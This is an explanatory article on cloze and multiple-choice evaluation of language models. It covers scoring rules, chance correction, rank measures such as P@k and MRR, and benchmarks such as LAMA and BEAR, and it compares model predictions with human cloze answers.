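# Cloze and multiple-choice tests of language models: how format and wrong options shape the score

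## What cloze and multiple-choice tests are

A cloze test presents a text with a word or phrase missing, and the test-taker supplies it. A multiple-choice test presents a question with a short list of possible answers, one of which counts as correct. Teachers and psychologists used both formats on people for decades before researchers applied them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Multiple choice is now a standard way to test language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) and found that 40.0% used multiple choice partially and 18.5% exclusively.

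### One item, given in five ways

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formats with a question about which option best describes a renewable energy source: coal, oil, solar or natural gas. A question together with its options is an *item*, and the question or incomplete sentence without the options is the *stem*. Solar is the *key*, the option that the test counts as correct. The other three, which it counts as wrong, are *distractors*. A tester can present this item to a model in at least five ways.

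| Format | What the model receives | What counts as its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open blank | "A renewable source of energy is ___" | The word the model finds most probable in the blank |
| Cloze scoring | The stem alone | The option whose text is the most probable continuation of the stem |
| Letter scoring | The stem and the options, lettered A to D | The most probable of the four letters |
| Written choice | The stem, the lettered options and an instruction to pick one | The option that the model names in its written reply |
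| Free answer | The stem, reworded to make sense without options | Whatever the model writes |

The first three formats depend on probabilities. A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For any text it receives, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and these are its next-token probabilities. The probability of a longer continuation is a product. For "natural gas" it is the probability of "natural" after the stem, times the probability of "gas" once "natural" is in place. Such products quickly become tiny, so testers work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The *log-likelihood* of a text is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, summed over its tokens:

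log P(option | stem) = log P(token 1 | stem) + log P(token 2 | stem, token 1) + …

In an invented example, a model gives "solar" a probability of 0.06 after the stem, "coal" 0.03 and "oil" 0.01. It gives "natural" 0.04 and "gas" after "natural" 0.5, so "natural gas" gets 0.02. The log-likelihoods are −2.81 for solar, −3.51 for coal, −4.61 for oil and −3.91 for natural gas, and cloze scoring records solar as the model's choice. This rule puts longer options at a disadvantage, because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Lee and colleagues therefore divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens. In this example the correction does harm, because natural gas rises to −1.96 and overtakes solar.

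Under both cloze scoring and letter scoring, the tester's program picks the answer by comparing the options' scores. The model writes nothing, so it "chooses" only in a loose sense. Cloze scoring shows the model one option at a time. Letter scoring shows it all four together, which lets it compare them but makes the answer depend on a label. The same model can get very different accuracies from the two methods.

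In formats without visible options, a model can give a true answer that the test does not list, such as "wind" for the open blank. For open blanks, testers therefore often use a rank measure, which records how high the expected word stands in the model's ordering. For free answers, they need a grader. In one current method, answer matching, a second model decides whether the reply means the same as a reference answer. Even when the model writes its choice from a list of options, a program has to find that choice in a reply that may run to several paragraphs. Bean and colleagues advise testers to check such programs for accuracy and bias before trusting the scores.

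Which format suits a model depends partly on its training. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a bare exam question, it may well produce another question, as an exam paper would, so testers usually score its probabilities and often put a few solved examples before the item. An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training on requests paired with suitable responses. The lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, from the RLHF Book, recounts that this training taught models to answer questions directly, which made it practical to grade their written replies. A *reasoning model* has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It might go through the four energy sources one by one before settling on C, so reading the letter probabilities straight after the options would test it without that reasoning.

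### Origins in tests for people

The multiple-choice question goes back to the American educator Frederick J. Kelly and *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915). Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, count its items among the first multiple-choice questions published, though Davidson, in *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, dates Kelly's invention to 1914. Kelly had written a dissertation on how unreliable teachers' marks were, and wanted a test that took less time to give and score. One exercise listed a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf and told children to draw a line around each animal useful on a farm. By Davidson's account, a child who drew the line under "cow" instead of around it got no credit. Another exercise left a gap in a sentence about a girl with a flag and offered "red", "see" and "come" to fill it.

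Kelly also had a theoretical reason for the format. Written answers mix the ability to understand a text with the ability to put that understanding into words, and Kelly wanted to measure only the first. Gray (1917), in *Studies of Elementary-School Reading Through Standardized Tests*, doubted that the test did this, because some exercises were close to puzzles. The hardest one for the middle grades had children compare how often certain letters followed one another in four words before deciding which words to underline. A child could understand such an instruction and still fail to carry it out, yet the scoring treated every wrong answer as a complete failure to understand. Gray thought Kelly had separated comprehension from writing but mixed it with the ability to carry out instructions. The format spread anyway, and within a few years most parts of the Army Alpha, the group intelligence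 test that the US Army gave recruits in the First World War, used multiple choice.

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure later, in 1953, to measure how readable a text is. The tester deletes every nth word, readers try to restore the missing words, and the share they get right is the measure. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the tendency to see a broken circle as whole. Matuschak (2022), in notes on Taylor's *"Cloze Procedure"*, quotes a passage in which Taylor distinguishes the procedure from the sentence-completion exercise. In a sentence-completion exercise, the tester picks the missing words beforehand to test particular points of knowledge, whereas Taylor deleted words mechanically. By that standard, the energy item with its open blank is a sentence-completion exercise, and so are many of the tests that language-model researchers now call cloze.

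Test writers then combined the two formats in the multiple-choice cloze, which offers a few candidate words for each blank. *Pedagogically Aligned Objectives Create Reliable Automatic Cloze Tests* (Ondov, Demner-Fushman and Attal, 2024) traces this format to work by Jonz in 1976. Markers no longer have to rule on synonyms and misspellings, but somebody has to find wrong options, called distractors. According to Ondov and colleagues, a distractor must not make sense in the blank, but it must be plausible enough that a reader needs the passage to rule it out. Distractors should also differ in meaning from one another, because a reader can infer that two near-synonyms are both wrong.

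Chapelle and Abraham (1990), in *Cloze method*, measured how adding options changes a cloze test. They made four tests from one magazine article and gave one to each of 201 university students who were not native speakers of English. Two of the tests had the same blanks. Students who had to supply the words themselves averaged 50.9%, and students who chose from four words averaged 82.3%. The options also changed how scores correlated with other tests. Scores on the fill-in version correlated at 0.695 with a separate vocabulary test, while scores on the multiple-choice version correlated at only 0.180. The multiple-choice version's correlation with a reading test, 0.862, was the highest in the study. These correlations are rough because each group had only about fifty students, but the drop for vocabulary is still hard to reconcile with the idea that choosing a word is just an easier way of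 showing that one can produce it.

### The formats in language-model testing

Both formats were easy to adapt to language models because these models are already trained on a cloze task with the blank at the end. MCTest (2013) consists of short children's stories with four-option questions. The Children's Book Test (2015) gives twenty sentences from a children's book, then a twenty-first with a word missing and ten candidates for the gap. LAMBADA (2016) removes the last word of a passage from a novel and lists no options. It includes only passages where people could guess the word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. LAMA (2019) turns recorded facts, such as a person's place of birth, into sentences with a blank. ARC (2018) consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, and MMLU (2020) has four-option questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.

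### Correcting for chance

A test-taker who picks at random among k options is right once in every k items on average. This rate, 1/k, is *chance accuracy*: 25% with four options and 10% with ten. An accuracy of 55% therefore means different things on the two tests, and the usual adjustment starts from a simple model of the test-taker. Suppose it knows the answer to a proportion p of the items and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

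accuracy = p + (1 − p)/k

and solving for p gives the *chance-corrected score*:

p = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1)

With four options, a score of 55% becomes (4 × 0.55 − 1)/3, or 40%. With ten options, it becomes (10 × 0.55 − 1)/9, or 50%. Random guessing scores zero, and anything worse is negative.

Tests for people have long used the same correction in another form, subtracting a fraction of the wrong answers from the number right. Lord (1950), in *A Note on the Validity of Scores Corrected for Guessing*, subtracts a quarter of the wrong answers, which is the version for five options. With four options the fraction is a third, so 55 right and 45 wrong on a hundred items again gives 55 − 15 = 40. The rule also affects how people answer. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes the usual instruction to leave an item blank if the answer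 would be a sheer guess among all the options. A model under cloze or letter scoring cannot leave an item blank, because one option always has the highest score. When no items are left blank and every item has the same number of options, the correction only rescales the scores and cannot change the order of models on a single test.

Rescaling can change the order of models when a ranking averages several tests. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that Hugging Face, which ran a public leaderboard of language models, for this reason rescaled every benchmark so that random guessing scored 0 and a perfect result 100. The score expected from guessing depends on the number of options, which can vary within a benchmark. Replying to the user Ilyasch2 in *Raw results to normalized results*, the leaderboard's staff listed three parts of the benchmark MuSR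 with two, five and three options, which give chance levels of 50%, 20% and 33.3%. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that only 83% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, have the advertised ten options. The others have between three and nine, so true chance accuracy is somewhat above the 10% that the leaderboard had assumed.

A more serious weakness of chance correction is its assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". It ignores partial knowledge. A test-taker who can rule out coal and oil, and then guesses between solar and natural gas, will be right half the time. On a test made up of such items, the corrected score would be 33%, although the test-taker did not know a single answer outright.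 In the tree-decay experiment, the students who chose among four words would have averaged about 63% if they had known 50.9% of the words and guessed blindly at the rest. They averaged 82.3%, which the formula corrects only to 76%. Most of the gain over 50.9% therefore came from something other than luck, presumably from recognising words they could not have recalled or from eliminating words that did not fit. Chance correction removes only the expected benefit of blind guessing, so the corrected score still includes every other benefit of seeing the options.

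### What a correct choice is evidence of

In psychology, *construct validity* is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and argues that it applies directly to language models. Researchers tend to report a result on a mathematics benchmark as though it were mathematical ability, but the people who rely on the model care about the benchmark only as a sign of that ability.

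Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. For the energy item, the phenomenon might be knowledge of elementary science, the task is picking one of four options, and the metric is accuracy. Each step rests on an assumption that needs defending, but only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence for the validity of their benchmark. High reliability, meaning that repeated testing gives similar results, does not show that a test is valid. The two versions of the tree-decay test were about equally reliable, at 0.80 and 0.76, but related to other abilities in quite different ways.

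A model that picks solar may well have learned which energy sources are renewable. It may instead have picked solar because the other options, coal, oil and natural gas, are all fossil fuels, which it could do without the question stem. It may tend to choose the letter C whatever the question, or it may have been trained on this item and its answer. The mark is the same in every case, so a correct choice alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

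## Scoring a missing word by its rank and probability

Given an open blank, such as "A renewable source of energy is ___", a language model assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The tester has to turn these probabilities into a score. The simplest method counts the item as correct if the expected word has the highest probability, and ignores the other probabilities. Other measures use more of them.

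### Precision at k, reciprocal rank and probability

*Precision at k*, written P@k, gives an item 1 if the expected word is among the model's k most probable words and 0 if it is not. The tester then averages over the items. P@1 is ordinary accuracy, while P@10 gives near misses full credit. The *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) gives them partial credit instead. If the expected word in item i has rank rᵢ, the item scores 1/rᵢ, and over n items

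MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)/n

Suppose two invented models complete the same three sentences:

| | Ranks of the expected words | P@1 | P@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Model B | 1, 40, 50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Both models have the same P@1 because each ranks the right word first once. The MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3 = 0.53 for one and (1 + 1/40 + 1/50)/3 = 0.35 for the other. MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. Moving the right word from second place to first raises its reciprocal rank by 0.5, while moving it from fiftieth to fortieth raises it by 0.005.

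Now suppose the tester turns model B's sentences into multiple-choice items with four options each, always choosing three distractors that the model ranked below the expected word. The expected word then has the highest probability of the four in every item, so accuracy rises from 33% to 100%, although the model and its probabilities have not changed. For the sentence where the expected word ranked 50th, using even one of the 49 higher-ranked words as a distractor would have made the item count as wrong.

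A rank also doesn't show how far apart the words' probabilities are. The expected word ranks first whether its probability is 0.90 or only 0.06, with the runner-up at 0.05. Testers who want to keep this difference use the expected word's probability. But a low probability can mean that the model gave a higher probability to a wrong word, or that it divided the probability among several good ones, such as "solar", "wind" and "biomass".

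### LAMA and the single right word

These choices shaped the results of LAMA, a benchmark that turns recorded facts into sentences with a blank. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to measure how many facts models had picked up from their training text. They started with facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For each relation in the factual databases, they wrote one template, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. Most facts came from T-REx, a collection that uses Wikidata, and covered 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. Others concerned people's births and deaths or common sense, or came from 305 questions in the reading test SQuAD, which they reworded by hand. The six models had vocabularies of very different sizes, and the right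 answer is less likely to rank first in a larger vocabulary, so they ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all six shared.

The best of the six was the large version of BERT, a 2018 model that learned to restore masked words from the text on both sides. Its P@1 was 32.3% on T-REx, 19.2% on common sense, 17.4% on the SQuAD questions and 10.5% on births and deaths. Random guessing among 21,000 tokens would score almost nothing, so correcting for chance would barely change these scores. Always giving a relation's most common answer is a stronger baseline, which scored 22.0% on T-REx. Within T-REx, BERT-large scored 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with one object, such as capitals, but only 24.3% on relations in which a subject can have several, such as shared borders.

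The choice of k changed how good BERT-large looked. On the SQuAD questions, a system that first searched for relevant articles scored 37.5% at P@1, compared with 17.4% for BERT-large. At P@10 the gap shrank, with the search system at 63.5% and BERT-large at 57.1%. On T-REx, BERT-large ranked the expected word in its top ten in about 60% of cases and in its top hundred in about 80%.

Petroni and colleagues printed sample predictions that show why so many expected words narrowly missed first place. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and the expected answer, Florence, the same log probability to one decimal place, −1.8. Rome ranked first, so P@1 counted the near-tie as an error. P@1 also counted two answers as errors that were not false. BERT-large ranked "Labour" above the expected "Labor" for the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes,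 and "wings" above the expected "feathers" for "Birds have ___".

Synonyms and spelling variants of an answer split the probability among themselves. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) gives an example in which rewording a correct answer from "devoted" to "dedicated" raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94. The paper proposes translating each candidate answer into another language and back, collecting the variants this produces, and adding up their probabilities. This helps only with the variants that the translation produces.

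### Faults in LAMA's items

Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew, because the wording of a template affects the result. Jiang (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, supported this by searching automatically for better wordings. A model may fill in the right profession for "Obama worked as a ___" but not for "Obama is a ___ by profession". Using better prompts and combining them raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%.

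The lower-bound argument holds only if a right answer reflects knowledge of the fact, but some names in LAMA let a model guess. *E-BERT* (2019) points out that people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian, so a model can answer correctly about someone it has no information on. It also introduced LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA without the items whose names help too much. In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021), the smaller version of BERT scored 39.6% on LAMA and 30.7% on LAMA-UHN. Awkward templates can therefore make a LAMA score too low and telling names can make it too high, and the score alone does not show which effect is larger.

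*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) lists further faults in LAMA. The test accepts only single-token answers, and models split words differently. One version of BERT treats "Togo" as one token, while another splits it into "To" and "go". The single-token rule would exclude 32% of 194 country names for one version and 27% for the other. The rule also makes models awkward to compare. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) had to drop about 15% of LAMA to fit the vocabulary of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and warned against comparing the two models' scores directly.

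The answers are also unevenly distributed. In the relation that places a location on a continent, the answer is Antarctica in 72% of cases because the sample contains so many small Antarctic islands. Some items have several true answers. Wiland and colleagues note that for "Germany shares a border with ___", Poland is the expected answer in LAMA and Denmark is counted as an error. Petroni and colleagues describe removing a subject's other recorded objects from the ranking to prevent this, but that can work only where the data include them.

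Sensitivity to wording may have declined since. Wiland and colleagues found that one rewording of the template for capitals cut the smaller BERT's accuracy by about 80% but did not hurt the Llama 2 models. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), two ways of paraphrasing the questions lowered Gemma3-12B's multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU from 56.7% to 55.5% and 54.3%. Such averages can change little while individual answers change in both directions, and the paper shows paraphrases that changed Gemma's answer. The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that changing word forms in the prompt raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's performance on fill-in-the-blank tasks by 4.8% on average, while the other five groups of changes, including syntax and vocabulary, had no average effect.

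### Ranking a closed set of answers

Filling a factual blank involves two tasks, which Dufter and colleagues call *typing* and *ranking*. For "Paris is the capital of ___", typing means finding that the answer must be a country, and ranking means finding which country. They removed the need for typing by letting the model choose only among the objects that occur with the relation, about 151 on average. With this restriction the smaller BERT scored the 39.6% mentioned above, compared with 31.1% on T-REx when it could choose any of the 21,000 tokens.

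Dufter and colleagues then gave the same task to fastText, a much simpler method that represents each word as one fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. It picked the candidate whose numbers were closest to those of the subject. FastText was given the subject, such as "Paris", but not the relation, such as "is the capital of", and it still scored 41.2%. Word association alone can therefore match BERT's score, which casts doubt on what that score means. The researchers note two limits to the comparison. FastText overtook BERT only with a vocabulary of 500,000 tokens or more, and it scored 26.9% with BERT's own vocabulary of about 30,000. The restricted list also contained only candidates of the right type, so fastText didn't have to work out what type of answer was needed, which BERT does well and would be hard for fastText.

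Wiland and colleagues built their benchmark, BEAR, around closed sets of this kind. For each fact they write one sentence per candidate answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu". The sentence with the highest log-likelihood counts as the model's choice. This method allows answers of several words and works for both masked-word and next-word models. In their example, Kampala scores highest at −6.2, followed by Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos Aires (−9.8). BEAR has 7,731 items in 60 relations. Most relations have between 5 and 25 candidate answers, and within a relation each answer is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always giving the same one. Each item has one correct answer, and they removed subjects whose names contain it, such as the Apple Watch for the relation that links a product to its maker. They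 also wrote three templates per relation and averaged the results.

Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models on BEAR. The best, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored 66.9%, and BERT-large scored 19.9%, against a chance accuracy of 4.7%. BERT-large had scored higher on T-REx, at 32.3%, even though the expected answer there competed with 21,000 others instead of about twenty. The two benchmarks contain different facts, but BEAR was still harder when Wiland and colleagues compared them on the relations they share, using the same scoring method. They attribute this to BEAR's balanced answers and the removal of names that hint at the answer. Extra candidates also add little difficulty when most are of the wrong type. Petroni and colleagues had noticed that BERT-large's wrong answers were usually of the right type, so most of the 21,000 tokens had little chance of being chosen.

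A closed set of options also solves the problem of several good answers. He, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pre-trained Language Models Interpret Similes as Smart as Human?*, hid the adjective in similes such as "as ___ as a newborn lamb". Because more than one adjective may suit a simile, they let the model choose among four, and had people check that the three distractors did not fit. Without further training, RoBERTa's large version chose correctly in 79.0% of similes from general text and 87.4% of those from quizzes, while people scored 87.6% and 93.6%. A correct choice in the lamb example means that the model gave "innocent" a higher probability than "delicious", "legal" and "guilty", but it might still have filled the blank with something absurd if it had not been limited to those four words.

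### Related wrong words, negation and misleading words

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) scored the same sentences, taken from experiments on human language processing, by rank and by probability. In one example, a man cannot get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing something. People expect "lipstick", and the test compares it with "mascara", which is related but wrong, and "bracelet". On 34 such items, BERT-large ranked the expected word first in 35.3% and among its top five in 52.9%. It gave the expected word a higher probability than both wrong words in 79.4%, but in only 58.8% was the lead greater than 0.01. Even that lead is very small compared with the gap in people's answers, since on average 74% of people supplied the expected word and almost nobody supplied either of the others.

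Scrambling the words of the first sentence cut BERT-large's P@1 from 35.3% to an average of 17.4%, so about half of its successes did not depend on word order. Ettinger suspects that some of these came from words that strongly suggest the answer, such as "touchdown" for football.

Another set of sentences reversed who did what to whom. BERT-large ranked "served" first both after "which customer the waitress had" and after "which waitress the customer had", so the word's rank did not distinguish the two. But its probability was 0.6 higher after the first phrase, where it makes sense. Across all 88 sentences, BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the right order in 86.4% of cases, but by more than 0.01 in only 43.2%.

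In the negation test, which produced the starkest result, BERT favoured the true word in every affirmative sentence and the false word in every negative one. For example, it gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" both after "A robin is a ___" and after "A robin is not a ___". But in a small extra set of sentences that people might naturally say, such as one about how hard smokers find quitting, BERT-large favoured the true word in all the negative cases. Ettinger suggests that such sentences are more common in the training text. People seldom write that a robin is not a tree, so a model can predict text well without giving "tree" much probability there. The probability of a word in a blank measures how likely the text is, which is only sometimes a guide to whether it is true.

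Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, showed that these results depended heavily on small test sets. Ettinger's simple negation sentences used only 18 subjects. They made two larger sets of about 750 sentence pairs each, one from a template and one with GPT-3. On affirmative sentences, BERT's P@5 fell from 100% to between 54% and 65%. Adding "not" changed BERT-large's top prediction in 33.3% of the original pairs, and in 53.5% and 40.3% of the pairs in the new sets. They take this as a sign that earlier work understated sensitivity to negation, but their measure is weaker than Ettinger's because the new word can still make the sentence false. They also asked two people to complete 100 of their new role-reversal sentences, and the answers matched the expected word only 10% of the time. Since people miss the expected word too, low P@k scores on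 such sentences are weak evidence of a model's weaknesses.

Adding one word can change a model's first choice. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) adapted the priming experiment from psychology, in which an earlier stimulus influences a later response. For "Birds can ___", BERT-large assigned a probability of about 0.61 to "fly" and 0.06 to "talk". When they put "Talk?" in front of the sentence, "talk" rose to about 0.82 and "fly" dropped to about 0.08. They repeated this on LAMA items that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its P@1 started at 100%. The table shows the drop in P@1 for the largest group, 7,034 facts from T-REx.

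| Example of what came before "Munich is located in ___" | How they chose the word | Fall in P@1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dinosaurs? | At random | 22.1 |
| Somalia? | A right answer to another item with the same relation | 48.3 |
| Prussia? | A wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly for this item | 59.9 |
| Prussia? and 20 short neutral sentences | As in the row above | 41.2 |

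P@1 doesn't register a drop in the correct word's probability if that word still ranks first. BERT-large gave "dog" a probability of about 0.90 in "A beagle is a type of ___". With "Pigeon?" placed before the sentence, it gave "dog" about 0.27 and "pigeon" about 0.25. The item still counted as correct because "dog" ranked first.

Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT mostly matches the sentence to similar text rather than recalling facts. They assume that people would ignore the added word, which seems safe for a question about birds but less so for one about an obscure person's birthplace. Words also often recur within a text, so the drop may reflect BERT's tendency to predict repetition more than missing knowledge. Further training reduces the problem. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) concludes that training with explicit facts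 makes models much more resistant to such changes. When Kassner and Schütze trained BERT to label artificial sentences true or false, it learned to classify both affirmative and negated ones without error.

### Comparing models with people's answers

Many blanks have no factually correct answer, so the best available standard is what people write. Psychologists call the share of people who fill a blank with a given word its *cloze probability*. *Language Models for Cloze Task Answer Generation in Russian* (Nikiforova, Pletenev and colleagues, 2020) analysed data in which everyone continued some sentence openings with the same word, while an opening that means "on the swamps" drew 87 different words. Requiring one particular word is reasonable when everyone agrees on it, but not when answers vary that much.

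Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, compared models with people on 3,085 English sentences with the last word missing, each with at least 100 human answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's three most common answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee", in that order. The top three from Pythia-160M, a small model from a family whose members differ mainly in size, were "swarm", "bee" and "new". Both "hive" and "swarm" make sense, so ranking them differently from people is not necessarily a mistake. Over the whole set, the model ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time, and it ranked answers that people rarely gave too high.

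Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, repeated the comparison with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They ranked only the words that people had given, and correlated each model's ranking with the words' ranking by popularity among people. This correlation is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The best model reached 0.48. It still ranked people's most common answers too low, and words that three in four people had given received a probability of only about 0.25.

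Part of that shortfall could arise because a model spreads its probability over some 50,000 tokens, while a hundred people produce far fewer words. Jacobs and Grobol checked this by rescaling the model's probabilities so that those of the human answers added up to 1. The probabilities were still too low for most answers, though they may have been slightly too high for the most popular ones. Their handling of long words can't explain the shortfall either. They used only the first token of each answer, and the probability of "was" as a first token covers "wasp" and everything else that begins with it, so the probability of the whole word could only be lower.

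Larger Pythia models matched people's order better, with diminishing returns. The two studies differ on whether models' answers resemble people's in meaning. Jacobs and colleagues found in 2024 that human and model answers formed distinct clusters, and concluded that models cannot replace people in cloze experiments. The 2026 study is more favourable to large models, but the gain was slight on one measure, which compares the words closest in meaning to a given answer in the human data with those in the model's. The overlap rose from 48.7% for a model with 70 million parameters to 49.8% for the one with 2.8 billion. All of these are small base models by current standards, and Jacobs and Grobol caution that the results may not carry over to models with further training, such as reinforcement learning.

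## Scoring the text of an answer or the letter of an option

When a test lists its options, the tester can compare the probabilities a model gives to the options' texts (cloze scoring) or to their letters (letter scoring). This choice can affect which of two models looks better. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. Llama2-13B and the newer Llama3-8B scored about the same under cloze scoring, 59.4% and 60.2%. Under letter scoring, Llama3-8B led by eleven points, 78.6% to 67.6%.

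### Four rules for comparing texts

Cloze scoring starts from the log-likelihood of an option *a* after a stem *s*. Testers turn it into a score by one of four common rules:

- Sum: log P(a | s)
- Division by tokens: log P(a | s) / number of tokens in a
- Division by characters: log P(a | s) / number of characters in a
- Subtraction: log P(a | s) − log P(a | u)

In the last rule, *u* is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", so the second term measures how probable the option is without the question. Researchers call the difference *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI.

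The rules can select different answers to the same item. Suppose a model gives "solar" (one token) a log-likelihood of −2.0 and "natural gas" (two tokens) −3.0. Without the question, the values are −7.0 and −6.0.

| Rule | Solar | Natural gas | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.0 | −3.0 | Solar |
| Division by tokens (1 and 2) | −2.0 | −1.5 | Natural gas |
| Division by characters (5 and 11) | −0.40 | −0.27 | Natural gas |
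| Subtraction | 5.0 | 3.0 | Solar |

Dividing by the number of tokens offsets the sum's bias towards short options but can overcorrect. If "natural" contributes −2.9 to the total and "gas" only −0.1, because "gas" is almost certain after "natural", the second token raises the average without making the answer any better. Subtraction measures how much the question changes each option's probability. The question makes "solar" about 150 times as probable as it was without the question (e⁵) and "natural gas" about 20 times (e³), so "solar" wins.

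No rule is best on every test. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, compared them on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, without solved examples in the prompt. Each of these three tests favoured a different rule for the largest GPT-3:

| Test | Sum | Division by tokens | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
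| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

Subtraction did best overall, coming first or tying for first on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model's size. Holtzman and colleagues suggest why it failed on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases about, for example, water evaporating and condensing, and subtraction lowers the scores of common phrases. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings, which tend to be on topic but strangely worded. Strange wording lowers an ending's probability with or without the context, so subtraction removes most of this clue that an ending is wrong.

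Gu and colleagues compared the four rules on 15 base models and chose one rule for each test. They used subtraction for ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, whose options often have unusual wording, and division by characters for MMLU, HellaSwag and three others. On average, the chosen rules scored within about one point of the best rule for each model. For BoolQ, where every answer is "yes" or "no", they kept the plain sum. Division by characters gave some models slightly higher scores there, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

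### Competition between wordings of one answer

As in an open blank, synonyms can take probability from the expected answer. Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface form competition* and argue that scoring by the plain sum therefore understates models' ability. In their example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, and give less to "whirlpool bath" than to "puddle". On a question about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "Canada" below "USA" but above "U.S. of A."

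Subtraction should reduce the problem, because a rare wording such as "whirlpool bath" also has a low probability without the question. Dividing by the number of tokens may work partly for the same reason. Rare wordings tend to split into more tokens, so an option's length roughly indicates how improbable it is in general.

Holtzman and colleagues tested their account on COPA, in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than the correct answer, "it was 3 AM". They then reversed the item and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both options are then scored on the same text, so their wordings do not compete for probability. In this direction, GPT-3 gave the correct answer the higher score. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered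 the correct answer's log-likelihood from about −16 to −20 in the original direction, but the reversed score stayed at about −12.

The totals are less persuasive than the example. Reversing the items raised the plain sum's accuracy for four of the eight models and lowered it for three. For the largest GPT-3, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, whereas subtraction on the original items reached 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues point out that the reversed sentences are less natural. That could have hidden a gain, but it also means the experiment cannot show how much the competition had lowered accuracy.

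Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could matter at all. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. In general, competition cannot change the choice when

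1 − (total probability of all options) < (probability of the top option) − (probability of the runner-up)

Listing the options in the prompt makes this condition much easier to meet, because the model then gives those options most of its probability. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the choices made by instruction-tuned models on any of three tests.

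Accuracy rose with the probability of the options for two of the six models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. The base models GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B were most accurate when the options had the least probability, with a correlation of −0.84 on MMLU for both. If competition were the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen with the options' probability in these models too. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that showing the options without the question raised the options' total probability on MMLU from 0% to 67% on average but did little for accuracy. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and the total probability by only 3 points.

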